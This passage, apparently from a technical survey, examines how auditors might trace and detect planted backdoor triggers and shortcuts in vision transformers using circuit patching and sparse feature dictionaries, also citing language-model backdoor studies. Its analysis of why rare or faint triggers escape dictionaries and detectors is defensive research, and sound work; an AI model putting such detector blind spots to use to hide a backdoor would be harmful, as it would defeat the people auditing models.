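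The auditor next finds the layer at which the information reaches the CLS token. To do this, the auditor runs the network on a truck without the square but replaces the CLS token at one layer with the one from the triggered image. The label stays "truck" if the information is still in the corner at that layer. If replacing the token after layer 8 has no effect but replacing it after layer 10 changes the label to "bird", the heads in layers 9 and 10 are the main candidates for moving the information.

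For each of these 24 heads, the auditor needs to know how much attention the CLS token gives the corner and what the head copies from there. Suppose one head gives the corner a weight of 0.6, and a weight of 1 would raise the bird-minus-truck difference by 5. Its direct contribution is 0.6 × 5 = 3, or 30% of the total change. Another head might give the corner a weight of 0.9 but copy a vector that affects neither score, and so contribute nothing directly. This calculation leaves out effects through later blocks and treats the final normalisation step as fixed. Patching the head's output includes those later effects and any change in the normalisation.

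Edge patching can then extend the path back to the corner and forward to the final scores. A dictionary for the corner tokens may show which features the important heads read. Kim and colleagues found early features that respond to particular rows, columns or patches of the image, so a trigger that works in only one place might use both a position feature and a yellow-square feature. Moving the square would test this. The auditor should also check how the square lines up with the patch grid, because one early feature for L-shaped corners stopped responding when the corner was split between patches, and a small square placed where grid lines cross can affect four tokens instead of one.

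A convincing circuit should pass several tests:

- When only its edges carry information from the triggered image, the network should still choose "bird" about as often as with the real trigger.
- When its edges carry information from the image without the square, and all others carry triggered information, the label should return to "truck".
- Disabling the circuit should leave the recognition of real birds intact. The TrojanNN result shows why average accuracy is not enough to check this.
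- A random circuit of the same size should have much less effect.
- A search with different images should find mostly the same edges. If disabling one circuit leaves the backdoor working, the auditor needs to look for a second path.

### Tracing without knowing the trigger

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a planted trigger to its target class in a vision transformer without prior knowledge of the trigger. Even for known triggers, the published results cover only parts of the path. Karayalçin and colleagues leave both the circuit and the search for an unknown direction to future work, and Żukowska and colleagues traced words they had added themselves. Huang and colleagues' DetectViT can flag an image when its trigger is unknown, but it does not trace the information to the label. Work on language models has gone further in separating the parts of the path, and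 *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features that detect a trigger well are often poor places to intervene.

The main obstacle in vision is the lack of paired images with and without the trigger. The backdoor's path is largely inactive on clean images, so patching between them will not reveal what the trigger does. An auditor might use another detector to make approximate pairs. If DetectViT flags an incoming image, painting over the area the attention heads focus on could produce a version without the trigger. For a model not yet in use, trigger inversion could supply an artificial trigger to paste onto clean images.

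Neither combination has an established success rate, and a reconstructed trigger could easily mislead the auditor. Tao and colleagues found that ordinary networks contain many natural backdoors, so the reconstructed trigger may force the target class through a different path from the planted trigger's. The resulting circuit could pass every test listed above and still describe the wrong trigger, because those tests only check whether it explains the images the auditor used.

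## Searching a feature dictionary for an unknown trigger

To trace a trigger, an auditor needs images that contain it. A feature dictionary might help produce them. If one of its features responds to the trigger, the auditor could find that feature first and then work out what activates it. The search method depends on the auditor's access. In the formulas below, $f_{j,t}(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on token $t$ of image $x$.

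### With triggered images

The easiest case is an auditor who has some triggered images and wants to know which features respond to them. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) ranks features this way to detect adversarial images. Its method, SAEgis, first scores each feature on each image:

$$q_j(x) = \max_t f_{j,t}(x)\cdot \log\big(1 + n_j(x)\big)$$

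Here $n_j(x)$ is the number of image tokens on which the feature is active. A feature with a peak of 5 on 16 tokens scores 14.2, while one with a peak of 1 on all 196 tokens scores 5.3. The score can therefore pick up a strong local signal as well as a weak one that covers the whole image. SAEgis then ranks the features by

$$r_j = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{attacked}}\, q_j(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{clean}}\, q_j(x)$$

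For a backdoor, the attacked images would be triggered copies of the clean ones, so that differences in content cancel out.

SAEgis keeps the 256 highest-ranked features and computes the average number of them active per token in a new image. It flags the image if this average is higher than for 98% of clean images. The method requires attacked images to choose the features, but only clean images to set the threshold.

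The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, and dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on 500,000 images. The attacks changed pixels slightly so that the model would describe a different picture. The table shows averages over three attacks, with equal numbers of clean and attacked test images. Precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked, and recall is the share of attacked images that the method flagged.

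| Method | Precision, same dataset | Recall, same dataset | Precision, new dataset | Recall, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations, three layers | 97.6% | 98.6% | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 96.2% |

The first row is a simple baseline that uses no dictionary. It checks whether an image's activations are closer to the average for clean images or the average for attacked ones. It did as well as SAEgis on the dataset that supplied the examples. On a new dataset, such as medical scans instead of ordinary photographs, the baseline flagged many clean images as attacked, and SAEgis did clearly better.

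Switching to a new attack hurt detection more than switching to a new dataset. At the layer that passes visual information to the language model, features chosen with an older attack detected 28% to 58% of images from two newer attacks, while features from the first vision block detected 83% to 98%.

Recall was stable only with at least 128 features, so the signal was spread over many of them. A search for a single "trigger feature" could miss a signal like this. The dictionary's reconstruction error also barely differed between clean and attacked images, so an auditor can't rely on a large error to detect a problem.

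SAEgis has no results for backdoors. Its adversarial images exploit weaknesses in an ordinary model, whereas a backdoor trigger works only because someone altered the weights. The trigger may also be plainly visible, such as a sticker.

An auditor who has triggered images can also add them to the dictionary's training data. In language models, *LLM Forensics* reports that single features can then detect the trigger almost perfectly. However, a feature may be active on triggered inputs only because it represents the class the network is about to output. In the truck example, this could be a general "bird" feature, which the auditor can recognise because it is also active on real birds.

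### With the training data

An auditor who has the training data, but does not know which images are poisoned, can look for features that concentrate in a few images with the same label. For each feature, let $A_j$ be the images on which it is strongest. The share of them with the most common label is

$$C_j = \max_c \frac{\big|\{x \in A_j : y(x) = c\}\big|}{|A_j|}$$

A high $C_j$ alone is weak evidence of a trigger, because a beak feature also activates mostly on images labelled "bird". Oh, Shin and Kim (*Sparsity as a Key*, 2026) trained a dictionary on the CLS token of a vision transformer and found that the most active features of different ImageNet classes hardly overlapped, so thousands of ordinary features would have a high $C_j$.

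With dirty-label poisoning, the triggered images share a label but otherwise show different things. The auditor can use this by ablating the feature on the images in $A_j$ and recording the new predictions. If $p_{jc}$ is the share of these images that the network now assigns to class $c$, a reasonable ranking is

$$R_j = C_j \cdot H_j, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c p_{jc}\log p_{jc}$$

Suppose a trigger feature is strongest on images of trucks, dogs and ships that are all labelled "bird". With that feature removed, the network should classify them correctly, which gives a high entropy $H_j$. With a beak feature removed, the network should still classify most real birds as birds, which gives a low $H_j$. The ranking fails for clean-label poisoning, where the triggered images really do show birds, and it may fail if the trigger acts through several features at once. Nobody appears to have tested the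 ranking on a backdoored classifier.

The ranking also requires the dictionary to have a feature for the trigger, and triggers are rare. Casper and colleagues, for example, put each of their patches on one in 3,000 ImageNet images. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels on images of 224 by 224. Their network was a ResNet50, but in a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, the trigger would cover the area of 16 of the 196 tokens. The share of training tokens that show it would be

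$$\frac{1}{3{,}000}\times\frac{16}{196} \approx 0.000027$$

or 2.7 in 100,000. In a full pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, about 6,800 of 251 million tokens would show the trigger. The true number of affected tokens would be somewhat higher, because a patch in a random position usually overlaps 25 tokens, although it covers only nine of them completely.

A dictionary gains a feature when that feature lowers the average reconstruction error. In a dictionary with 49,152 features and 64 active on each token, the average feature is active on 130 tokens in 100,000, about 48 times the number that show the trigger. A trigger feature therefore lowers the average error less than a typical feature does, unless the trigger changes the activations by an unusually large amount. A dictionary can still learn a feature this rare, since some dictionaries contain features that are active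 far less often.

The auditor can improve these odds by training a separate dictionary for each label, much as CRAFT does with the images the network assigns to one class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and a poisoning rate of one in 3,000 adds roughly 430 to the target class. The trigger would then appear in a quarter of the images with that label and in about 2% of their tokens, which is 750 times its share in the whole dataset. However, the auditor has to train and search 1,000 dictionaries, though each can be small.

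A clean audit set contains no examples of the trigger, so a dictionary trained on it is unlikely to have a feature specific to the trigger. A trigger such as a green star might still activate existing features for green things and pointed shapes, but no single feature would identify the trigger, and each would look harmless by itself.

### With a clean reference model

A reference model lets the auditor ask which features the suspect network uses differently. The simplest measure runs both networks on the same images, encodes their activations with one dictionary, and takes the difference in average strength:

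$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_x f_j\big(a_{\text{suspect}}(x)\big) - \operatorname{mean}_x f_j\big(a_{\text{reference}}(x)\big)$$

This makes sense only if a direction has the same meaning in both networks. That is plausible when one is a finetuned copy of the other, but not when they started from different random weights. Researchers who study finetuned language models also train SAEs directly on the differences between two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this approach with other designs.

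On clean images, $\Delta_j$ may show only harmless effects of the extra training, because the trigger is absent from the inputs of both networks. It becomes more informative when the auditor has a suspected trigger to try, perhaps from trigger inversion. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) runs clean and poisoned language models on clean and triggered inputs, which separates the effect of the trigger from that of the changed weights. The same idea for images gives

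$$I_j = \big(\bar f_j^{\,\text{sus, trig}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{sus, clean}}\big) - \big(\bar f_j^{\,\text{ref, trig}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{ref, clean}}\big)$$

where each $\bar f_j$ is an average strength. Suppose a yellow square raises a feature from 0.2 to 3.0 in the suspect network and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the reference. Any network that can see yellow squares might show the smaller rise of 0.7. The remaining 2.1 is specific to the suspect network.

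The TrojAI programme tried a comparison of this kind on text, with discouraging results. Reese and colleagues describe two RoBERTa question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The researchers trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the MLP output of each of the 12 layers and compared the sets of features active on neutral words, such as a year or a city name, in passages with and without the trigger. If the dictionary had learned a trigger feature, the two sets should have overlapped less in the backdoored model than in the clean one.

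The overlap was indeed lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the researchers compared entirely harmless passages, including ones with the control word "talkative". They therefore could not conclude that the dictionaries had learned a feature for the backdoor. Without the control word, the experiment might have looked like a success. Reese and colleagues suggest using more knowledge of the backdoor when training the dictionary, which would not help an auditor who lacks that knowledge.

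### With clean images only

An auditor with nothing but the network and clean images can still force each feature to a high strength $s$ and measure how much this raises the score $z_c$ of each class:

$$E_{jc} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[z_c(x;\, f_j = s) - z_c(x)\big]$$

Testing every feature this way is slow, so an auditor can rank them by attribution first and run the full test only on the top candidates.

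A strong effect on a class is normal for many features. At the rate Joseph and colleagues found for steerable features in CLIP, their full dictionary would contain about 5,400 of them. The auditor therefore needs to look for an effect that the feature's usual meaning does not explain. One option is

$$R_{jc} = E_{jc}\,(1 - P_{jc})$$

where $P_{jc}$ is the share of the feature's strongest clean images that the network assigns to class $c$. A beak feature with an effect of 4 on "bird" and a share of 0.9 scores 0.4. A feature with an effect of 3 whose strongest images nearly all show yellow signs, with a share of 0.05, scores 2.85. Features that are never active on clean images pose a problem because they have no strongest images and no normal strength to use for $s$. Many of them are probably leftovers from training, but a trigger feature could look the same.

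Even an accurate test produces many false alarms at this scale. If it wrongly flags one harmless feature in 1,000, it will flag about 49 of 49,152. If the dictionary also contains one real trigger feature, at most 2% of the flagged features will be trigger features. Searching all 12 layers would produce about 590 false flags, whether or not the network has a backdoor. To expect fewer than one false flag per dictionary, the auditor needs a false-flag rate below one in 49,152. Combining several tests can reduce the rate, but tests that rely on the same clean images are likely to share some mistakes.

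For each remaining candidate, the auditor can synthesise an image that activates it:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \Big[\max_t f_{j,t}(x) - \lambda\,\rho(x)\Big]$$

The penalty $\rho$ discourages noisy, unnatural pixels. Unlike in trigger inversion, the pixels only have to activate one feature. The auditor then pastes these pixels onto clean images and checks whether the label changes. This check is essential because it tests an actual input, whereas forcing a feature to a high strength may put the network in a state that no real image could cause.

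Casper and colleagues tried a version of this search with neurons. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, selected the ten that most raised the target class's score, and synthesised images for them. These images were less helpful for identifying the trigger than those synthesised for the target class's own output neuron, even though the researchers had specified the target class for the search. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many neurons with a strong effect on a class have little to do with the trigger. A dictionary feature might capture such a pattern, since one direction can combine several neurons. But many features with a strong effect on the class would still have little to do with the trigger, and a dictionary has many more candidates to examine.

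### Removing a suspicious feature

Once the auditor has a candidate feature, the next step is to remove it and observe the effect. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) is the most detailed test of such edits on image classifiers. Flovik trained small dictionaries on the final pooled activations of a ResNet18 and the CLS token of a base-size vision transformer, then averaged each feature's strength over the images of each class to find the class's dominant feature. An image synthesised from noise for one of these features developed the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

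Flovik changes the classifier's final weights permanently, so the edited network runs without the dictionary. To suppress feature $l$, the method multiplies each weight according to how much its input contributes to the feature's direction:

$$w'_{ci} = w_{ci}\,\max\big(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|d_{l,i}|\big)$$

Here $d_{l,i}$ is entry $i$ of the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. In the earlier two-neuron example, suppressing the wheels feature, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), with $\alpha = 1$ would keep 40% of the first neuron's weight and 20% of the second's. Fur would also lose 60% of its influence because it relies on the first neuron. Such edits can therefore affect other features that share neurons with the target.

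On Imagenette, a simple subset of ImageNet, editing the weights to suppress the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other classes mostly unchanged. The result was stable across ten dictionaries trained from different starting points. On CIFAR-100, where classes share more features, the edits did more damage to other classes. Suppressing activations while the network runs produced similar results on the same task, so the main benefit of editing the weights is that the change is permanent.

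Flovik also estimates how strongly a prediction depends on a feature, by finding the edit strength that brings the class score to zero:

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_i w_{ci}\,x_i}{\sum_i |d_{l,i}|\,w_{ci}\,x_i}$$

The sums run over the activations $x_i$ of the layer before the scores. A low value means the score depends heavily on the feature. An auditor could compare a suspicious image with ordinary images of the predicted class, since it would be odd for a "bird" score to collapse after a tiny edit to an unrelated feature. The formula worked well for the ResNet, but its estimates for the transformer were well below the true value.

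One SALVE result resembles a shortcut. A feature for towers was active on churches and on some old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, barely changed accuracy on churches and slightly improved accuracy on chain saws. The network had apparently learned to treat towers as evidence against a chain saw. An auditor would be unlikely to guess this from the images that activate the feature most strongly.

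None of the networks had a backdoor, and Flovik chose the main features using labelled images of the classes they represent. The church edit also stopped the network from recognising churches, whereas a backdoor repair must leave it able to recognise the target class.

### Looking for unusual images

Another approach is to check whether an image activates the features expected for its predicted label, without first identifying the trigger feature. Researchers have tested this on *out-of-distribution* images, which differ from the network's training data, for example by showing unfamiliar species or containing heavy noise. Unlike SAEgis, these methods do not need examples of what they are meant to detect.

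Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained top-k dictionaries on several layers of a vision transformer and a ResNet50. For each class and layer $l$, they stored the average feature vector $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images. A new image with feature vectors $z_l(x)$ and predicted class $\hat c$ gets the score

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \cos\big(z_l(x),\, \mu_{\hat c,l}\big)$$

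where $L$ is the set of layers. A low score means that the image does not resemble its predicted class internally. A truck with a patch trigger should get a low score in the early layers, where most tokens still represent parts of a truck, even if the final layer resembles "bird".

On eight sets of images with unfamiliar content, the transformer version had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best older method. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it missed 26% of the unfamiliar ones, and 84% in the hardest set. On the ResNet50, the advantage almost disappeared (0.896 compared with 0.893). Adding intermediate layers also helped a nearest-neighbour method that uses raw activations, so part of the improvement comes from the layers rather than the dictionary.

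Oh and colleagues look only at the CLS token, with a dictionary of 7,680 features. They take the features that are strongest on average in the predicted class, convert their strengths on the new image and in the class average into shares $P_i$ and $Q_i$, and compute

$$D = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

An image that activates the right features can still get a high score if their proportions are wrong. On five image sets, the method missed 41.0% of unfamiliar images at the same acceptance rate, slightly fewer than the best older method (43.4%). Its AUC of 0.873 was slightly lower than the best (0.876).

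Neither study includes a backdoored network or a planted trigger. Most of their test images are unfamiliar as a whole, whereas a triggered image is usually an ordinary photograph with a small change. Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar images activate the predicted class's main features, but more weakly than images that belong to the class. A backdoor that activates those features at full strength could therefore escape a check on the final CLS token. A check on earlier layers seems more promising, at least for patch triggers.

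If triggers are rare in deployment, most alarms could be false. For example, if one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images would produce about 500 false alarms for each triggered image. Karmacharya and colleagues use a vision-language model to name their features, which might help someone sort the alarms. But a name like "yellow square" requires a matching feature in the dictionary, and their dictionaries may not have one because they are trained on ordinary images.

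### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have searched a backdoored image classifier's sparse dictionary for an unknown trigger. SAEgis, SALVE and the out-of-distribution studies make such a search seem possible, but none shows how often it would succeed.

A direct test would start with a few dozen backdoored vision transformers and at least as many clean ones. The triggers should include patches, blended patterns, warps and natural objects at several poisoning rates, and some attacks should be designed to hide in the activations. Some of the clean networks should have strong shortcuts, because these cause many false alarms in other detectors. The auditors would not know which networks have a backdoor. One group of auditors would receive the training data, another a reference model, and a third only clean images.

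Showing that a method has a low false-alarm rate requires testing it on many clean networks. If it raises no false alarms on 20 clean networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it raised none on 60, the upper limit would be about 5%.

After the auditors have submitted their answers, the researchers should use the real triggers to check whether each dictionary contained a usable trigger feature. If the auditors missed a feature that was there, the ranking needs improvement. If there was no such feature, no ranking could have found it, and the problem is in the dictionary or its training images. Training several dictionaries per network would show how much the results depend on the random seed.

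The comparison should also include random directions, individual neurons and established detectors, all with the same images and computing time. For CLIP, a suitable competitor is *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a trigger-inversion method for models adapted by learning new text prompts. It detected 94% of the poisoned models using 1,000 unlabelled images, but it has no results for natural-object triggers and raises some false alarms. A dictionary search that flags fewer poisoned models could still be worthwhile if it shows the auditor what the trigger looks like, so the experiment should score flagging models and identifying triggers separately.

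## Finding shortcuts with dictionary features

Several studies have used feature dictionaries to study shortcuts, which are easier to investigate than backdoors because ordinary images contain the misleading cue. A dictionary trained on those images can learn a feature for the cue, and an auditor can check the result on the groups of images where the cue points to the wrong label. Removing a known shortcut requires different information from discovering an unknown one.

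### Removing a known shortcut from CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested removal on CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of short captions, one for each class. For Waterbirds, they tried to remove the background cue. For CelebA, they reversed the usual task, so that CLIP had to tell men from women and blond hair was the misleading cue. Their CelebA results are therefore not comparable with those from studies that predict hair colour.

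The method needs training images with labels for the cue. It selects every dictionary feature $j$ whose average strength is clearly higher when the cue is present:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{\text{cue}} f_j(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{no cue}} f_j(x) > \tau$$

It then ablates these features at one layer, and CLIP classifies the image from what remains. Joseph and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ on validation images. Under a strict rule, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. As controls, they repeated the search with residual-stream neurons and ablated random features. The table gives the worst-group accuracy at the best layer.

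| Ablated | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Selected dictionary features | 81.11% | 86.67% | 24.61% | 36.6% |
| Selected neurons | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Random dictionary features | 77.78% | 78.89% | 22.43% | 22.59% |

The selected features did better than both controls, and overall accuracy rose slightly even under the relaxed rule. But the gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% amounts to six images. The 81.11% is also the best result from 58 combinations of layer and dictionary, compared with only 12 layers for the neurons, so there were more chances for a high score by luck. On Waterbirds, even 36.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two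 classes.

Ablating neurons left the Waterbirds accuracy exactly the same at every layer, probably because the search found no threshold that helped and selected one that removed nothing.

The best layers for Waterbirds were earlier than those for CelebA (layer 2 compared with layers 7 and 8 under the strict rule). Joseph and colleagues suggest that a broad cue such as a background mixes with other features as it moves through the network, while a local cue such as hair becomes easier to separate in later layers. Dictionaries trained on Waterbirds itself brought no gain under the strict rule and reached at most 30.22% under the relaxed one, less than the best dictionary trained on ImageNet.

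### Written words that mislead CLIP

Joseph and colleagues used almost the same procedure against typographic attacks. They added words to ImageNet photographs, compared the features on the altered and original versions, and selected the features that responded to the words. To catch text features this step missed, they added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 features at the last layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points.

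The tests used three sets of images containing misleading words: RTA-100, the PAINT set, and a set by Materzyńska and colleagues. The main competitor was Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token to put before the class name in the caption and leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
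| Dictionary features ablated | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The dictionary did about as well as Defense-Prefix on two sets and somewhat worse on the third, where combining the two worked better than either alone. The two defences therefore seem to correct partly different mistakes. Removing attention heads, as Hufe and colleagues did, also works, with a similar loss of ordinary accuracy, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods.

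This is a much clearer success than the Waterbirds result. One likely reason is that the researchers could write words on any photograph and compare two versions of the same picture, whereas Waterbirds images with different backgrounds also show different birds. An auditor could make the same comparison with a backdoor trigger, but only after identifying it.

### Discovering a shortcut from the network's mistakes

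In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts without labels for the cue. The auditor needs the network's weights and an audit set with ordinary class labels.

The method uses the network's mistakes to tell shortcuts from real evidence. When the network misses a landbird, the picture still shows the bird's body, so the forest background is probably missing. When it mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the picture shows no landbird's body but probably does show a forest. A feature is therefore suspicious if correcting missed landbirds would switch it on and correcting false landbirds would switch it off.

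To find such features, the method first learns a small dictionary for each class using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), as CRAFT does. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Vitry and colleagues used image patches of 50 pixels and ten features per class. The activations come from the last ReLU layer before the class scores.

Next, the method takes each misclassified image and asks how its activation $a$ would have to change to make the correct label more likely. It answers this with a single gradient step:

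$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(h(a), y)$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the network, $y$ is the correct label and $d$ is the step size. The step changes the activation and leaves the weights alone. After setting any negative values to zero, the method expresses both $a$ and $a'$ in terms of the class's dictionary features. Let $I_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ has a positive strength and 0 otherwise. The score for a class is

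$$S_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{missed}}\big(I_j(a') - I_j(a)\big) + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{false}}\big(I_j(a) - I_j(a')\big)\Big]$$

The first average covers the class's images that the network missed (false negatives), and the second covers images of other classes that it wrongly assigned to this one (false positives).

Suppose the network misses 40 landbirds. A forest feature is active on 4 of them before the gradient step and on 30 after it, an increase of 26/40 = 0.65. The network also mistakes 50 waterbirds for landbirds, and the step reduces the number with an active forest feature from 45 to 15, a decrease of 30/50 = 0.60. The forest feature's score is the average of the two, 0.625. The number of images with an active beak feature might rise from 30 to 34 among the missed landbirds and fall from 10 to 5 among the mistaken waterbirds, for a score of 0.1.

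Vitry and colleagues flag features that score above 0.55. They chose this threshold on Waterbirds, where outlines of the birds let them measure how much of a feature's top patches was background. For features above 0.55, the average was more than 80%. An audit with this method needs no labels for the cue, but the threshold was set on a benchmark where the cue was already known.

### What suppressing the flagged features achieved

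To test whether the flagged features mattered, Vitry and colleagues merged the dictionaries of all classes, subtracted the flagged features from each test image's activation and rescaled the result to the activation's original length. The network then classified the image without retraining. The table shows averages over ten training runs. For CelebA, the task is the usual one of recognising blond hair, with gender as the misleading cue.

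| Dataset and network | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after | Worst group before | Worst group after | Worst group, random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet18 | 82.1% | 86.4% | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 95.3% | 94.9% | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is fairly convincing, because removing the same number of random features did not help. On CelebA, the random control varied by 17.9 points in either direction, so that comparison gives little evidence of whether the choice of features mattered.

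On Waterbirds, the flagged features also matched the known cue, the background, much better than other features did. Vitry and colleagues measured the match with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Among the statistically significant pairs, the average correlation with the background was 0.39 for flagged features and 0.15 for others. An automatic labeller described the flagged features' top patches with terms such as "bamboo" and "wave", so an auditor could easily guess the problem.

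On CelebA, the flagged features had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other features, and no feature exceeded 0.4. The flagged patches showed hair, lips, foreheads, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender is spread over the whole face, while the method examines small patches. Hair length and make-up partly indicate gender, which may be why suppressing the flagged features still helped. But one flagged feature for the class "blond" mostly shows blond hair, so an auditor could not tell from the patches whether it represents long hair, which is a shortcut, or the hair colour the network is supposed to recognise.

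A third test used handwritten digits in which colour was the misleading cue. The flagged features matched the colours well, but suppressing them did not repair the network. Worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. The dictionary probably mixed colour and shape too closely for one to be removed without the other.

The digit experiments also included networks trained without the colour shortcut. The method still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 features per network, again depending on the audit set, and suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. No feature in these networks scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have avoided these false alarms, but it would also miss more real shortcuts.

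### Why the method misses an absent trigger

The score depends on mistakes that the cue causes. The Waterbirds network makes many of these because its test images often break the usual pairing of bird and background. A backdoored network makes almost none on clean images. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, a ResNet18 with a patch trigger misclassified about 550 of 10,000 clean images, compared with about 530 for a clean network, and none of the misclassified images contained the patch.

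The dictionary would also lack a feature for the trigger, because none of the audit images shows it. The gradient step on a missed bird might well move the activation towards the trigger's direction, since this would raise the "bird" score. But the dictionary could only represent this movement with the features it has, such as beaks and sky. Vitry and colleagues note that the audit set must contain images with the cue, and that a network with few errors may need deliberate stress tests.

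Even if the audit set contains a few natural-object triggers, such as the forks that Casper and colleagues used, the signal would be weak. If the network misclassifies 40 pictures as cicadas and three of them contain forks, a fork feature that disappears from all three adds only 3/40 = 0.075 to the second average, and half of that to the score.

A few triggered images with correct labels would help, because each would count as a false positive for the target class. An auditor with such images can also take the simpler approach of directly comparing features on triggered and clean images, as SAEgis does with adversarial images.

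### Shortcuts that nobody planned

Researchers who evaluate a method on Waterbirds know in advance which shortcut to look for, unlike auditors of real models. Dictionaries have already revealed some shortcuts that nobody planned, such as the graffiti feature that Kim and colleagues found in the circuit for "freight car". Finding such features systematically is difficult because no one can look through tens of thousands of features by hand.

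Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate part of this search. For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their vectors in a model such as CLIP:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops and $F$ is the CLIP image encoder. About 30 crops were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. An auditor can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose averages lie closest to that word.

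The auditor can also compare all neurons with a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. For a network that detects melanoma, the valid list might come from the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use to assess a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Neurons that match neither list are the most interesting to an auditor who does not know what to look for. SemanticLens works on neurons, but Dreyer and colleagues point out that it would apply equally to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In either case, SemanticLens can only describe what the available images show.

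*Token discarding* starts from single images instead of features. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed one of the 196 patch tokens at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. They divided the largest fall from removing a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from removing one inside it. If removing a watermark token lowers the probability by 0.12 and removing the most important object token lowers it by 0.04, the ratio is 3, so the network relies more on the watermark than on any one part of the object.

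On ImageNet images that all three transformers classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a transformer trained with labels, 0.68 for a Masked Autoencoder and 0.35 for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. These networks have the same architecture, so training affects how much they rely on the surroundings. The method also picked out real watermarks. In a case study on mammograms, some images got high ratios because the networks gave weight to tissue outside the breast.

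A high ratio does not always mean a shortcut. Space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls had some of the highest average ratios, but they are often so small that the rest of the scene is useful evidence. The method also needs a bounding box for every image. Removing tokens from a triggered image could reveal a small patch, but a larger trigger might still work after any one token is removed.

Some shortcuts are invisible even to someone looking at the right images. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces can correlate with what the image shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network can then use the trace of a long lens as evidence for football.

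Stojnić and colleagues tested the cause by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varying how often its images followed the assignment. When more images followed it, the networks' activations predicted the compression setting better, and the setting interfered more with recognising the content. The networks also became more sensitive to other traces, such as those of resizing, that the researchers had not linked to the class. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale images to ordinary training reduced this sensitivity and raised accuracy on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

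This study used simple linear classifiers and nearest-neighbour tests, not dictionaries. A dictionary might well contain a feature for heavy JPEG compression, but the images that activate it most would seem to share only their subject, football, so an auditor would probably name the feature after that. The linear classifiers avoided this problem only because the researchers already suspected that compression was a cue and could label images for it. Faint backdoor triggers would cause the same problem.

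### Rival methods without a dictionary

Several methods reduce shortcuts without trying to find readable features. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from the same kind of mistakes as Vitry and colleagues. They take images that the network correctly assigns to a class and images of other classes that it wrongly assigns to it. The method then learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each image's final activation $v$ onto the space they span:

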